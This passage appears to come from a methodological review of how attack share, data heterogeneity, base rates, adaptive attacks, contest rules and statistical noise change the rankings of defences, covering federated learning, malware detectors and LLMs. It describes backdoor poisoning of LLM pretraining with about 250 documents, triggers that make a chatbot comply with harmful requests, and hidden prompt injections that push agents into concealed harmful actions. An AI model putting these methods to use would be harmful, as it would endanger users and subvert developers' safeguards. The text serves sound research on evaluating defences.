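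TQ came first at every share in both sweeps, but none of the six attacks was designed specifically to defeat it. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) reports more mixed results for its own rule, which penalises updates that are suspiciously similar as well as those that are far from the rest. The paper tests the rule with 2, 4 and 6 attackers among 20 participants, and the type of attack affected the ranking much more than the share did. Against attackers who stay close to the honest average, PRODIGY was far ahead at every share, with 61.9% accuracy against 20.7% for the next-best rule when there were six attackers. Against attackers who reverse their own updates, it came last at every share, though the difference was clear enough to rule out chance only in the test with two attackers.

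The attacked share that a defence can tolerate also depends on how participants train. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Blades*, ran about 1,500 trials with attacked shares from 0% to 40%. The developers of a defence called DnC had reported that it withstood several attacks by up to 20% of participants when each participant took one training step per round. When Li and colleagues let participants take 20 steps, which is closer to normal practice, DnC failed on pictures of clothing with only 5% of participants reversing their updates.

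### When participants have different data

People type different things on their phones, so honest updates differ. The more they differ, the further an attacker can stray without standing out. In the contamination model, attack strength was measured in units of the spread of honest scores, so if that spread doubles, an attack four units away becomes only two units away.

Khan and colleagues found that about half of the 50 papers had tested defences with participants whose data were alike. They measured the effect of this choice on the trimmed mean, using pictures of clothing. Giving participants very different data lowered accuracy from 88% to 86% without an attack, and from 80% to 59% when 20% of participants were attackers.

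Differences in data can also reverse a ranking while the attack stays exactly the same. Wang and colleagues kept six attackers among 20 participants and changed how much of the training data they sorted by digit before handing it out, so that some participants saw mostly sevens and others mostly twos. These are the accuracies of two rules against the reversed and multiplied average:

| Share of data sorted by digit | Median | Huber |
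|---|---|---|
| 50% | **86.8%** | 80.2% |
| 60% | 52.8% | **81.1%** |
| 70% | 9.2% | **82.3%** |

At 70% the median does no better than guessing. But a different attack reduced Huber's rule to 9.8% in all three settings, so Huber's rule is not safer in general.

When people's data differ greatly, using no defence can work better than using one. Ergisi and colleagues trained a model on handwriting from 100 people, 30 of whom reversed their updates. Plain averaging reached 87.3%, while six defences reached between 79.2% and 82.9%. If the updates were similar in size and direction before any were reversed, the 30 reversed ones would cancel 30 honest ones, and the other 40 would keep the average pointing the right way. A defence that treats unusual handwriting as an attack discards honest updates and may keep reversed ones. When the attackers sent very large updates instead, plain averaging fell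 to 3.2% and PRODIGY reached 87.9%.

### A number of documents instead of a share

The attacked share is a natural unit for measuring an attack on an average, because the bias the attack causes is proportional to that share. It may be the wrong unit for an attack on a language model that learns from public web pages, because the attacker decides how many pages to plant but not how much other text the developer collects.

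Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested which of the two matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, the usual recommendation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

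A poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers used perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, to compare the model's output with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled.

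The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 for every model size and amount of text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model but 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model therefore looks about 22 times as vulnerable if we compare the share of text that was enough to plant the backdoor, but about as vulnerable as the smaller one if we compare the number of documents.

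An experiment with a fixed share would not have revealed this. Some earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. At the average length of these poisoned documents, that share would be about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one, far more than it takes to poison either.

This is probably because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response. An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs lacks this advantage, because the clean data train the model to respond correctly to those inputs.

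The tests only narrow each model's minimum to between 100 and 250 documents, so the "near-constant" number could still vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between model sizes. That is small compared with a more than 20-fold difference in training text, but the minimum could still grow somewhat with model size. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant.

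Souly and colleagues found similar results for more targeted behaviours. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and the amount of clean data made little difference.

The attack's success also depended on how the researchers spread the poisoned documents through training. The attack on the German-switching model needed more poisoned documents when they made up a large part of each training batch. The researchers suggest that the model has to train on poison in a certain number of separate steps. Clean training after the last poisoned document also slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. Two models that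 look equally vulnerable at the end of poisoning could therefore differ after further training.

### The share of incoming inputs that are attacks

The earlier comparison of spam filters at different attacked shares left out false alarms. Suppose a company can choose between two detectors. Detector A catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs. Detector B catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean inputs.

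Detector A makes the right decision on 95% of inputs whatever the share p, because it does equally well on both kinds. Detector B's accuracy is

0.80p + 0.995(1 − p) = 0.995 − 0.195p.

If half of the inputs are attacks, A is more accurate than B, which is right 89.75% of the time. The two tie when the attacked share p is 0.045/0.195, or about 23%, and B is more accurate at any smaller share. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and clean inputs is convenient to build, but it would favour A even if nearly all the inputs in service were clean.

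Suppose that one input in a thousand is an attack. These are the results for 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Detector B | 80 | 20 | about 500 | 13.8% |

The last column is the precision. Someone who checks A's alarms will find about 53 false ones for every real attack, compared with about six for B. Overlooking this effect when attacks are rare is called the base-rate fallacy.

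Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them, however. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time here, more often than either A or B. Accuracy also treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm, the two detectors cost the same when

p/(1 − p) = (difference in false alarm rates) / (c × difference in catch rates) = 0.045/(0.15c).

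This gives a crossing point of 23% for c = 1, as before, and about 0.3% for c = 100. With c = 100, the total cost for the 100,000 inputs in the table is 5,495 for A and about 2,500 for B, so B still has the lower total. If 1% of the inputs were attacks, the totals would be 9,950 for A and 20,495 for B. A company that knows how costly its errors are can therefore choose between A and B if it knows whether the attacked share is above or below the crossing point, even if it doesn't know the exact share.

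The calculation takes both detectors' error rates as fixed, but an operator can usually move a detector's threshold. If A caught more than 80% of attacks with its threshold raised until it flagged only 0.5% of clean inputs, it would be better than B at any share, and the apparent reversal would only reflect a badly chosen threshold.

### Android malware at 10% and at 90%

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect with real malware detectors. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malicious ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and the study used 10%. But the developers of MaMaDroid, a well-known detector, had reported a score of up to 0.99 on a test where 86% of the apps were malware.

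That score is F1, defined as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of attacks caught. It depends heavily on the share of inputs that are attacks. In the invented example, A scores 0.79 and B scores 0.87 if 10% of inputs are attacks, but A scores 0.97 and B scores 0.89 if 90% are.

Pendlebury and colleagues compared the detectors MaMaDroid and DREBIN on 129,728 apps, training both on apps from 2014 and testing them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They also varied the share of malware in the training data, which here is controlled by the researchers, not an attacker.

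| Malware in training data | Malware in test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | **0.58** | 0.32 |
| 90% | 10% | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| 10% | 90% | **0.62** | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.94 | **0.96** |

DREBIN is clearly better at the realistic share of malware and slightly worse when the training and test data are both mostly malware. Changing the share in only one of them does not reverse the ranking, so the composition of the test data cannot fully explain the reversal. Detectors trained mostly on malware probably learn to flag more apps, which causes few false alarms when few of the test apps are harmless.

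The high scores in the last row are also less impressive than they look. When 90% of the apps are malware, a program that flags every app has an F1 of 0.95, better than DREBIN and almost as good as MaMaDroid. At 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18. The two-point lead in the last row is therefore very little evidence of which detector recognises malware better, but the 26-point lead in the first row is real evidence.

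The right share of malicious inputs depends on the application. Pendlebury and colleagues note that malicious files are a minority among Android apps but a majority among programs downloaded to desktop computers. A test with 90% malware might suit a scanner for desktop downloads, but it misrepresents an app store.

They also found it unrealistic to mix apps from different years in the training and test data. When both sets included apps from all three years, at 10% malware, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. Training only on older apps cut these scores to 0.58 and 0.32, because the detectors could no longer learn from close relatives of the malware in the test. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with regular retraining. It recommends comparing them over the period that matters to the user, such as the next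 three months.

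## Adaptive attacks and human attackers

A real attacker might study a defence, such as the aggregation rule TQ, and look for a way around it. An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. Adaptive attacks can reverse a ranking even when the limits on the attacker stay the same.

### What a fixed attack compares

Suppose a researcher has two collections of attack prompts and two chatbot defences, with these success rates:

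| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection X | **10%** | 40% |
| Collection Y | 70% | **20%** |

Running only X makes A look safer, and running only Y makes B look safer. Each test treats the defences equally in one sense, since both face the same prompts, but it favours the defence those prompts happen to work less well against. An attacker who could choose would use Y against A, succeeding 70% of the time, and X against B, succeeding 40% of the time, so B is safer against that attacker.

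A fixed test compares the success rates of a single attack against defences A and B. An adaptive test compares the highest success rate that any permitted attack can achieve against A with the highest against B. Researchers can't try every attack, so in practice they compare the highest success rate they found against each defence, and the true maximum may be higher.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on two open models. In the fixed attack, the researchers sent each of 300 harmful requests once, in set wording. They then had another language model write a prompt for each request, read the reply and revise the prompt, for up to ten attempts. The defences tested included the self-reminder, which adds a note about safety after the user's message, and spotlighting,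 which marks the message as data that the model should not obey. The layered defence combines the two and has the model review its answer before releasing it.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
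| Layered | **9.7%** | **45.0%** | **4.0%** | **11.7%** |

On Qwen, the defences ranked in the same order against the revising attacker as with fixed prompts. On Llama, spotlighting was one point ahead of the self-reminder with fixed prompts and 15 points behind it against the revising attacker. The one-point lead amounts to three requests out of 300, too few to show which defence was better, though Bayoumi and colleagues describe the fixed-prompt result as a wrong ranking.

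The revising attacker had more attempts as well as more information, and on Qwen the extra attempts mattered more. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 requests without showing the attacker any replies. Against the undefended model, 33 requests succeeded with fixed prompts, 70 with hidden replies and 72 with visible replies. Against the layered defence, the numbers were 11, 41 and 48. They did not run this control on Llama, so the change of order there could also come mostly from repeated attempts.

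*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to ignore attacks, ACT and BCT, and trains a separate attacker against each defended model. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed attacks, but the trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT. On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but neither withstood its trained attacker.

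*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. On one small model, the highest attack success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks reached a 50% success rate against some defences that had looked strongest in the fixed tests. However, the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones a subset of 40 that the researchers call vulnerable, so part of the rise may come from the choice of cases.

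### Twelve defences attacked again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four filter out suspicious text, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly does not know. The researchers used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second was a language model that learned from its own successes and failures. The third was a search program that kept the most promising texts and varied them, and the fourth was more than 500 people competing in a contest.

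Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded against most of these defences more than 90% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist hidden instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, because the attack could not have succeeded in most of their scenarios.

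They also warn against ranking the twelve by these figures, since the benchmarks and attacks differed. But they tested seven of the defences on the same 80 tasks, with the same limit of 800 queries per task. These are the success rates of a standard fixed attack and of the adaptive search:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, fixed | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive |
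|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% |
| PIGuard | **0%** | **71%** | **1%** | **61%** |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% |
| MELON | **0%** | 89% | 23% | 95% |

On Gemini, the defences ranked in mostly the same order under the fixed attack and the adaptive search. Of the 21 pairs of defences, 15 kept their order, three reversed, and three were tied in one of the tests. On Llama, 11 pairs kept their order and nine reversed, and Model Armor moved from second worst to second best. However, all the defences on Llama except PIGuard were within 12 points of each other under the fixed attack, a difference of about ten tasks, so that attack had barely ranked them. On a third model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack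 never succeeded, with or without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

Someone who picked PIGuard based on the fixed attack would have made a good choice by this measure, but would have expected almost no attacks to succeed. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed, from 74% without a defence to 39%.

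### Unequal effort

The developers of a low-ranked defence could object that the attackers tried harder against it. The results for MELON, one of the defences that rely on a secret, show that this can change a defence's rank. On Llama, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, which would rank the defence second of seven. With information about how MELON worked, the search succeeded 95% of the time, which ranks the defence fourth. Against the filters, the search also received each filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker might never see.

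A fixed attack is also unfair, though less obviously. Whoever wrote its prompts put their effort into attacking the systems of the time. Nasr and colleagues point out that many developers use known attacks to design or train their defences, so a public collection of prompts can favour defences built with similar examples.

The objection is much stronger against a ranking than against a finding that a defence fails. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however long it took to find. But if attackers break defence A after a month of work and fail to break defence B in an afternoon, we know too little about B to rank the two.

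Researchers can make the comparison fairer by fixing the budget and letting the attack vary, as Bayoumi and colleagues did with ten attempts and Nasr and colleagues with 800 queries. A fixed budget still doesn't guarantee an equally good search against each defence. One defence may give the attacker more useful feedback than another, and a query limit doesn't count the time people spend studying a defence beforehand.

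### Checking that an attack works

A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by planting a weakness in an image classifier and checking whether the attack finds it. They replace only the network's last layer. Around each test image, they pick some random points well inside the permitted limit and others exactly on its edge, and train the new layer to tell the two groups apart. These edge points are then successful alterations. An attack passes if it finds a successful alteration for at least 95% of the images. It should also do clearly better than random guessing, because otherwise the test was too easy.

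The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One attack found a successful alteration for only 4% of the images because an error in its code changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. After the researchers corrected the error and lengthened the search, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The test also wrongly passed two flawed evaluations and wrongly failed four improved attacks that had broken their targets.

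In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced another case of false robustness to a single line of code in SABRE, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. SABRE's developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time at a limit of 8/255, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. But their code left the attack with only a crude estimate of how the cleaning step responds to small changes in the pixels. When Carlini removed that estimate, SABRE's robust accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the code three times, and each time a small change to the attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less.

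SABRE's published results already contained warning signs. On a set of speech recordings, its accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under one of the attacks. It also kept about 93% accuracy when attacks were allowed changes large enough to turn any image plain grey. The developers replied that removing noise can make attacked inputs easier to classify, and that an attack might not find the changes that are possible in theory.

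The paper also made a rival defense, adversarial training, look weaker than it was. Attacks on handwritten digits succeeded more than 70% of the time against the SABRE developers' version of it, compared with 11% for a correct version. The developers explained that they had used a shorter training procedure. They had also claimed robustness to "adaptive attacks", but they meant choosing the most suitable existing attack for each input, not designing one against SABRE. A claim of robustness to adaptive attacks is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper describes the attack.

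For language models, a simple first check is to run the attack with the defence switched off. The fixed attack that never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini could not reveal anything about the defences. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two standard collections of prompts because the prompts succeeded against undefended models only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time. Researchers also need to read the apparent successes. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called StruQ, their automated attacker learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but showed nothing about StruQ.

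### People against software

Nasr and colleagues compared the human participants in their contest with the search program on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison overstates an individual's advantage, because up to about 500 people tried each combination and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

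The share of human attempts that succeed is a poor basis for ranking defences. Participants attacked six models with and without each of five defences, and in 17 of these 30 comparisons the success rate was higher with the defence. Attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% with it. A filter only blocks text, so it probably did not make the model more likely to follow malicious instructions, and the difference more likely comes from who attacked and how.

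The prizes may be part of the explanation. The contest paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, so anyone with a working attack had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. Suppose someone needs 100 attempts to find an attack and then submits 50 shorter versions, half of which work. Their success rate rises from 1% to 17%, although the system is no weaker.

### A public contest with hidden instructions

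*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages or code that an AI agent would read while working for someone else. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and kept it from the user. Of the 271,588 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 succeeded.

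Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios and Opus in 13. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that Claude models were also the most robust in an earlier contest with 22 models in spring 2025, so the top of the ranking stayed the same across different scenarios and model versions.

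Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model, and the attacks transferred unevenly. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. The attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models but never on Opus, so a tester who used only those attacks would conclude that Opus is invulnerable.

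Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. It is also possible that the people who broke Opus were the most skilled or had refined their attacks on other models first.

Gemini was by far the most vulnerable model in the contest, but in the rerun Qwen3 VL 235B and Nova 1 Premier did worse, at 53% and 51% compared with Gemini's 45%. Using the same attacks on every model removes differences in how much attention each one received. It also brings back the problem of a fixed attack, since the collection contained 344 attacks that had broken Gemini and only 44 that had broken Opus.

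### How the rules affect the ranking

Participants in the late-2025 contest chose their own targets, and people may give up on a model that keeps refusing. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names and making the default choice effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. Uneven attention is therefore unlikely to explain the 17-fold gap between Opus and Gemini.

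Smaller gaps are less reliable. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and one person contributed all 63 successes in the most widely effective group of attacks, which worked on nine models. If that person had concentrated on different models, the order in the middle of the table might have changed. The roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus also provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would, because many came from the same people trying similar ideas.

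Prize rules affect which targets people spend time on. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming*, participants in the spring 2025 contest earned no extra points for breaking the same model twice in the same scenario, and ties went to the fastest. Those rules rewarded people for breaking many easy targets quickly. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that another contest, set around an email assistant, gave bonus points for challenges that few teams had solved, which made difficult targets more attractive.

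What attackers know can also affect the rankings. In the late-2025 contest, participants could read the conversation leading up to their hidden text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would often have to guess. Hiding the conversation would probably lower every success rate, but not necessarily by the same proportion, so the order could change. Contests also differ in what they reveal about defences. Participants in the email contest knew which defences they faced (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025), whereas those in Nasr and colleagues' contest did not know whether there was a defence at all.

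Even the wording of the attacker's instructions can affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an AI attacker 45 versions of the instructions for finding a model's weaknesses and ran 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also did better, but all 45 versions came from five source texts, so the effect of the examples is hard to separate from other differences between those texts.

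### Why a contest is not deployment

In a contest, hundreds of people try ideas that the researchers may not have thought of, and change their approach when something fails. But the organisers still decide what the attackers want, where they can place their text and what counts as success. In the late-2025 contest, the organisers gave the agent only one turn, asked companies to turn off their usual filters, and disabled extended reasoning in most models. Every attempt was an attack, so the contest could not test how a system copes when attacks are rare. Participants also had permission to attack, so they did not risk losing an account or being prosecuted, as a criminal would.

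Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because the attackers had so much information. More skilled attackers or a longer contest could still have produced higher rates. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

Later contests may come closer to real conditions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Gray Swan repeated this contest several times up to August 2026 and has since organised a public one against agents running in production software. Even there, participants compete for prize money, whereas a thief would choose targets based on what could be stolen.

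## Audits of published experiments: researchers' choices and chance

Researchers who simulate attacks on their own defence set the rules themselves and can change them after seeing the results, whereas the organisers of an attack contest fix the rules before the first attempt. Even researchers who act honestly may report a winning defence that would not have won under other reasonable settings.

### How a winner can emerge without fraud

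In the earlier example of review scores with 5% fakes, the mean did better at an attack strength of 1 and the median did better at 3. Suppose one team favours the median and another favours the mean. The first team might try a strength of 1, decide that such a weak attack is unrealistic, and move on to 3. The second team could just as easily reject 3 as unrealistic, because a website would notice such extreme scores. Both teams would publish correct numbers, but their rankings would contradict each other.

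A team that can choose among its results can also benefit from chance. Suppose a new filter is exactly as robust as its rival, and the team compares them at 20 settings, using new messages each time. If chance alone gives the new filter a "significant" lead in 2.5% of comparisons, the probability of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines an attack that teaches a chatbot a made-up code and then sends harmful requests in that code. The researchers ran the attack in 36 configurations, varying how much the code scrambled the text and how many examples the chatbot saw. The best configuration succeeded 81% of the time against Mistral-7B and 17% against Llama 3.1 8B, but these figures were not typical. Someone could therefore make the attack look stronger, or a model look safer, by choosing which configuration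 to report.

Researchers also make choices when scoring. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 715,312 automated safety evaluations of 26 small language models. Many results were ambiguous, and the models' ranking changed substantially depending on how the researchers handled those results.

### A method built to have no advantage

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how much such choices can affect a study's results by inventing a plausible-sounding statistical method that they expected to be no better than existing ones. The method, AINET, predicts yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will have a complication. It modifies the elastic net, a standard regression that shrinks the influence of less useful variables. AINET uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to decide how much to shrink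 each variable's influence.

They first published a plan for a fair test, with 128 scenarios, 2,000 simulated data sets per scenario, and four methods to compare with AINET: logistic regression, the elastic net, the adaptive elastic net, and a random forest. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than logistic regression.

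The researchers then made AINET look superior in three steps:

1. They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when the data contained few cases per variable.
2. AINET still had at most a minor advantage over the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison.
3. AINET still failed to beat the remaining competitors in some conditions, so they reported only the conditions with few cases per variable.

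They had a plausible excuse for each omission. The remaining competitors still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and a similar one. Journals want concise papers, and the researchers could claim they had designed AINET for data with many variables and few cases.

Pawel and colleagues plot the apparent gain but don't give a number for it. They describe the gain over the elastic net as minor if it existed at all, but a reader of the doctored comparison would never see that result. Testing for statistical significance would do little to protect that reader, because with 2,000 repetitions the standard error of each average Brier score was about 0.0001 or less, so a difference of 0.0005 could be statistically significant. For scale, predicting a 5% risk for everyone, when 5% of people have the outcome, gives a Brier score of 0.0475.

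The study involves no attacker and cannot show how often researchers behave this way, but its three steps apply easily to attack simulations. Changing the simulated data corresponds to changing the strength, variance or share of the attack. Dropping the elastic net corresponds to leaving out a simple rival defence, and reporting only some conditions to showing only part of a robustness curve. A team can also search harder for attacks on a rival than on its own defence, or give the rival a poor training procedure, as happened to adversarial training in the SABRE paper.

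Public leaderboards leave less room for this, because everyone faces the same limit and attacks. Long searches also take a lot of computation to repeat. The warning therefore applies most strongly to new defences that developers test in their own set-ups.

New methods tend to perform best in the studies that introduce them. Bias is one possible reason, but developers also know their own method best, and later studies may use it for a purpose it was not built for. Sauer investigated these explanations by retesting two methods, each in the set-up from the other's original study.

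Pawel and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) provides a template. A published plan is weaker evidence for a simulation than for a medical trial, because researchers can always run the simulation before registering the plan.

### How common the problems are

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers for ten common problems. They skimmed ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and picked ones that used machine learning prominently, on subjects from malware to online scams. They admit that this selection was not free from bias. Two reviewers read each paper separately and then resolved disagreements with a third, giving the paper the benefit of the doubt.

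Each of the 30 papers had at least three of the ten problems. Testing only in the laboratory was a problem throughout 47% of the papers, and an inadequate threat model, which usually means ignoring attacks on the detector itself, was a problem throughout 17%. Each of these two problems affected more than half of the papers at least in part. The base-rate fallacy was present throughout only 10%, although 77% of the authors who answered a survey said it was frequent in security research. The survey had 49 respondents, who had written 13 of the papers, and people who worry about such problems may have been more likely to reply.

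A flaw in an experiment can inflate the scores without changing the ranking. In one test, Arp and colleagues compared two Android malware detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS, using harmless apps from Google's store and malware from Chinese stores. When they took the malware from Google's store too, the share of malware caught fell from 96% to 85% for DREBIN and from 88% to 73% for OPSEQS, so DREBIN stayed ahead.

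In two other case studies, a simple method beat the complex system the original researchers had proposed. One such system, Kitsune, detects network attacks with a group of neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a rule that raises an alarm whenever the number of packets in ten seconds is unusually high or low. In a staged infection with the Mirai malware, the rule caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%, when each flagged one harmless packet in a thousand. Counting packets was enough because the attack was so conspicuous. Arp and colleagues do not claim that the rule would catch a real infection, which would probably make up a tiny part of the traffic.

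A later review, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), is a follow-up rather than a replication, because it looks for a different set of nine problems, which arise with language models. It covers all 72 papers the researchers found on language models and security at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, which largely avoids the selection problem. Every paper had at least one of the nine problems, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases.

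The most common problem, found in 74% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact version of the model. A change of version can reverse a ranking. Evertz and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to extract a secret from each of several OpenAI models. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against the next. Two versions of GPT-4 fell in between, at 8.1% and 9.6%. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4" could therefore report either one as safer, depending on which versions it tested.

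### Eight successes against twelve

A researcher who fixes every setting in advance can still rank chatbots in the wrong order by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds on 8 of 100 prompts against chatbot A and on 12 of 100 against chatbot B. The standard error of a success rate s measured on n prompts is √(s(1 − s)/n), and an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of s. If the two chatbots were tested on separate random samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors.

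| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 8% | 2.7 points | 2.7% to 13.3% |
| Chatbot B | 12% | 3.2 points | 5.6% to 18.4% |
| B minus A | 4 points | 4.2 points | −4.3 to 12.3 points |

The data are consistent with B being anywhere from 4 points less vulnerable than A to 12 points more vulnerable. Because this interval contains zero, the order is what *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls statistically unresolved. Even if the true rates were 8% and 12%, about one such test in seven would put the chatbots in the wrong order. At those rates, a test would need about 880 prompts per chatbot to have an 80% chance of resolving the order.

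Using the same prompts for both chatbots usually helps, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others. Researchers can then apply McNemar's test, as *Safety Game* (2025) does, which uses only the prompts on which the chatbots differ. The clearest possible result here would be that all eight prompts that broke A also broke B, and four more broke only B. If the chatbots were equally vulnerable, all four would still break the same chatbot one time in eight, so even this result would leave their order unresolved.

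Large benchmarks have the same difficulty when scores are close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. Of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, four were too close to rank reliably. The number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similar results on questions from the same subject. Many attack tests are much smaller, with a few hundred prompts.

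### What a clean result can establish

When harm is rare, a model may pass a test without a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence such a result provides for a test with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection. If the prompts are independent, a model with a true harm rate p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)⁵²⁰.

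| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result | Chance at half that rate | Evidence for the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.78 bits (a factor of about 14) |
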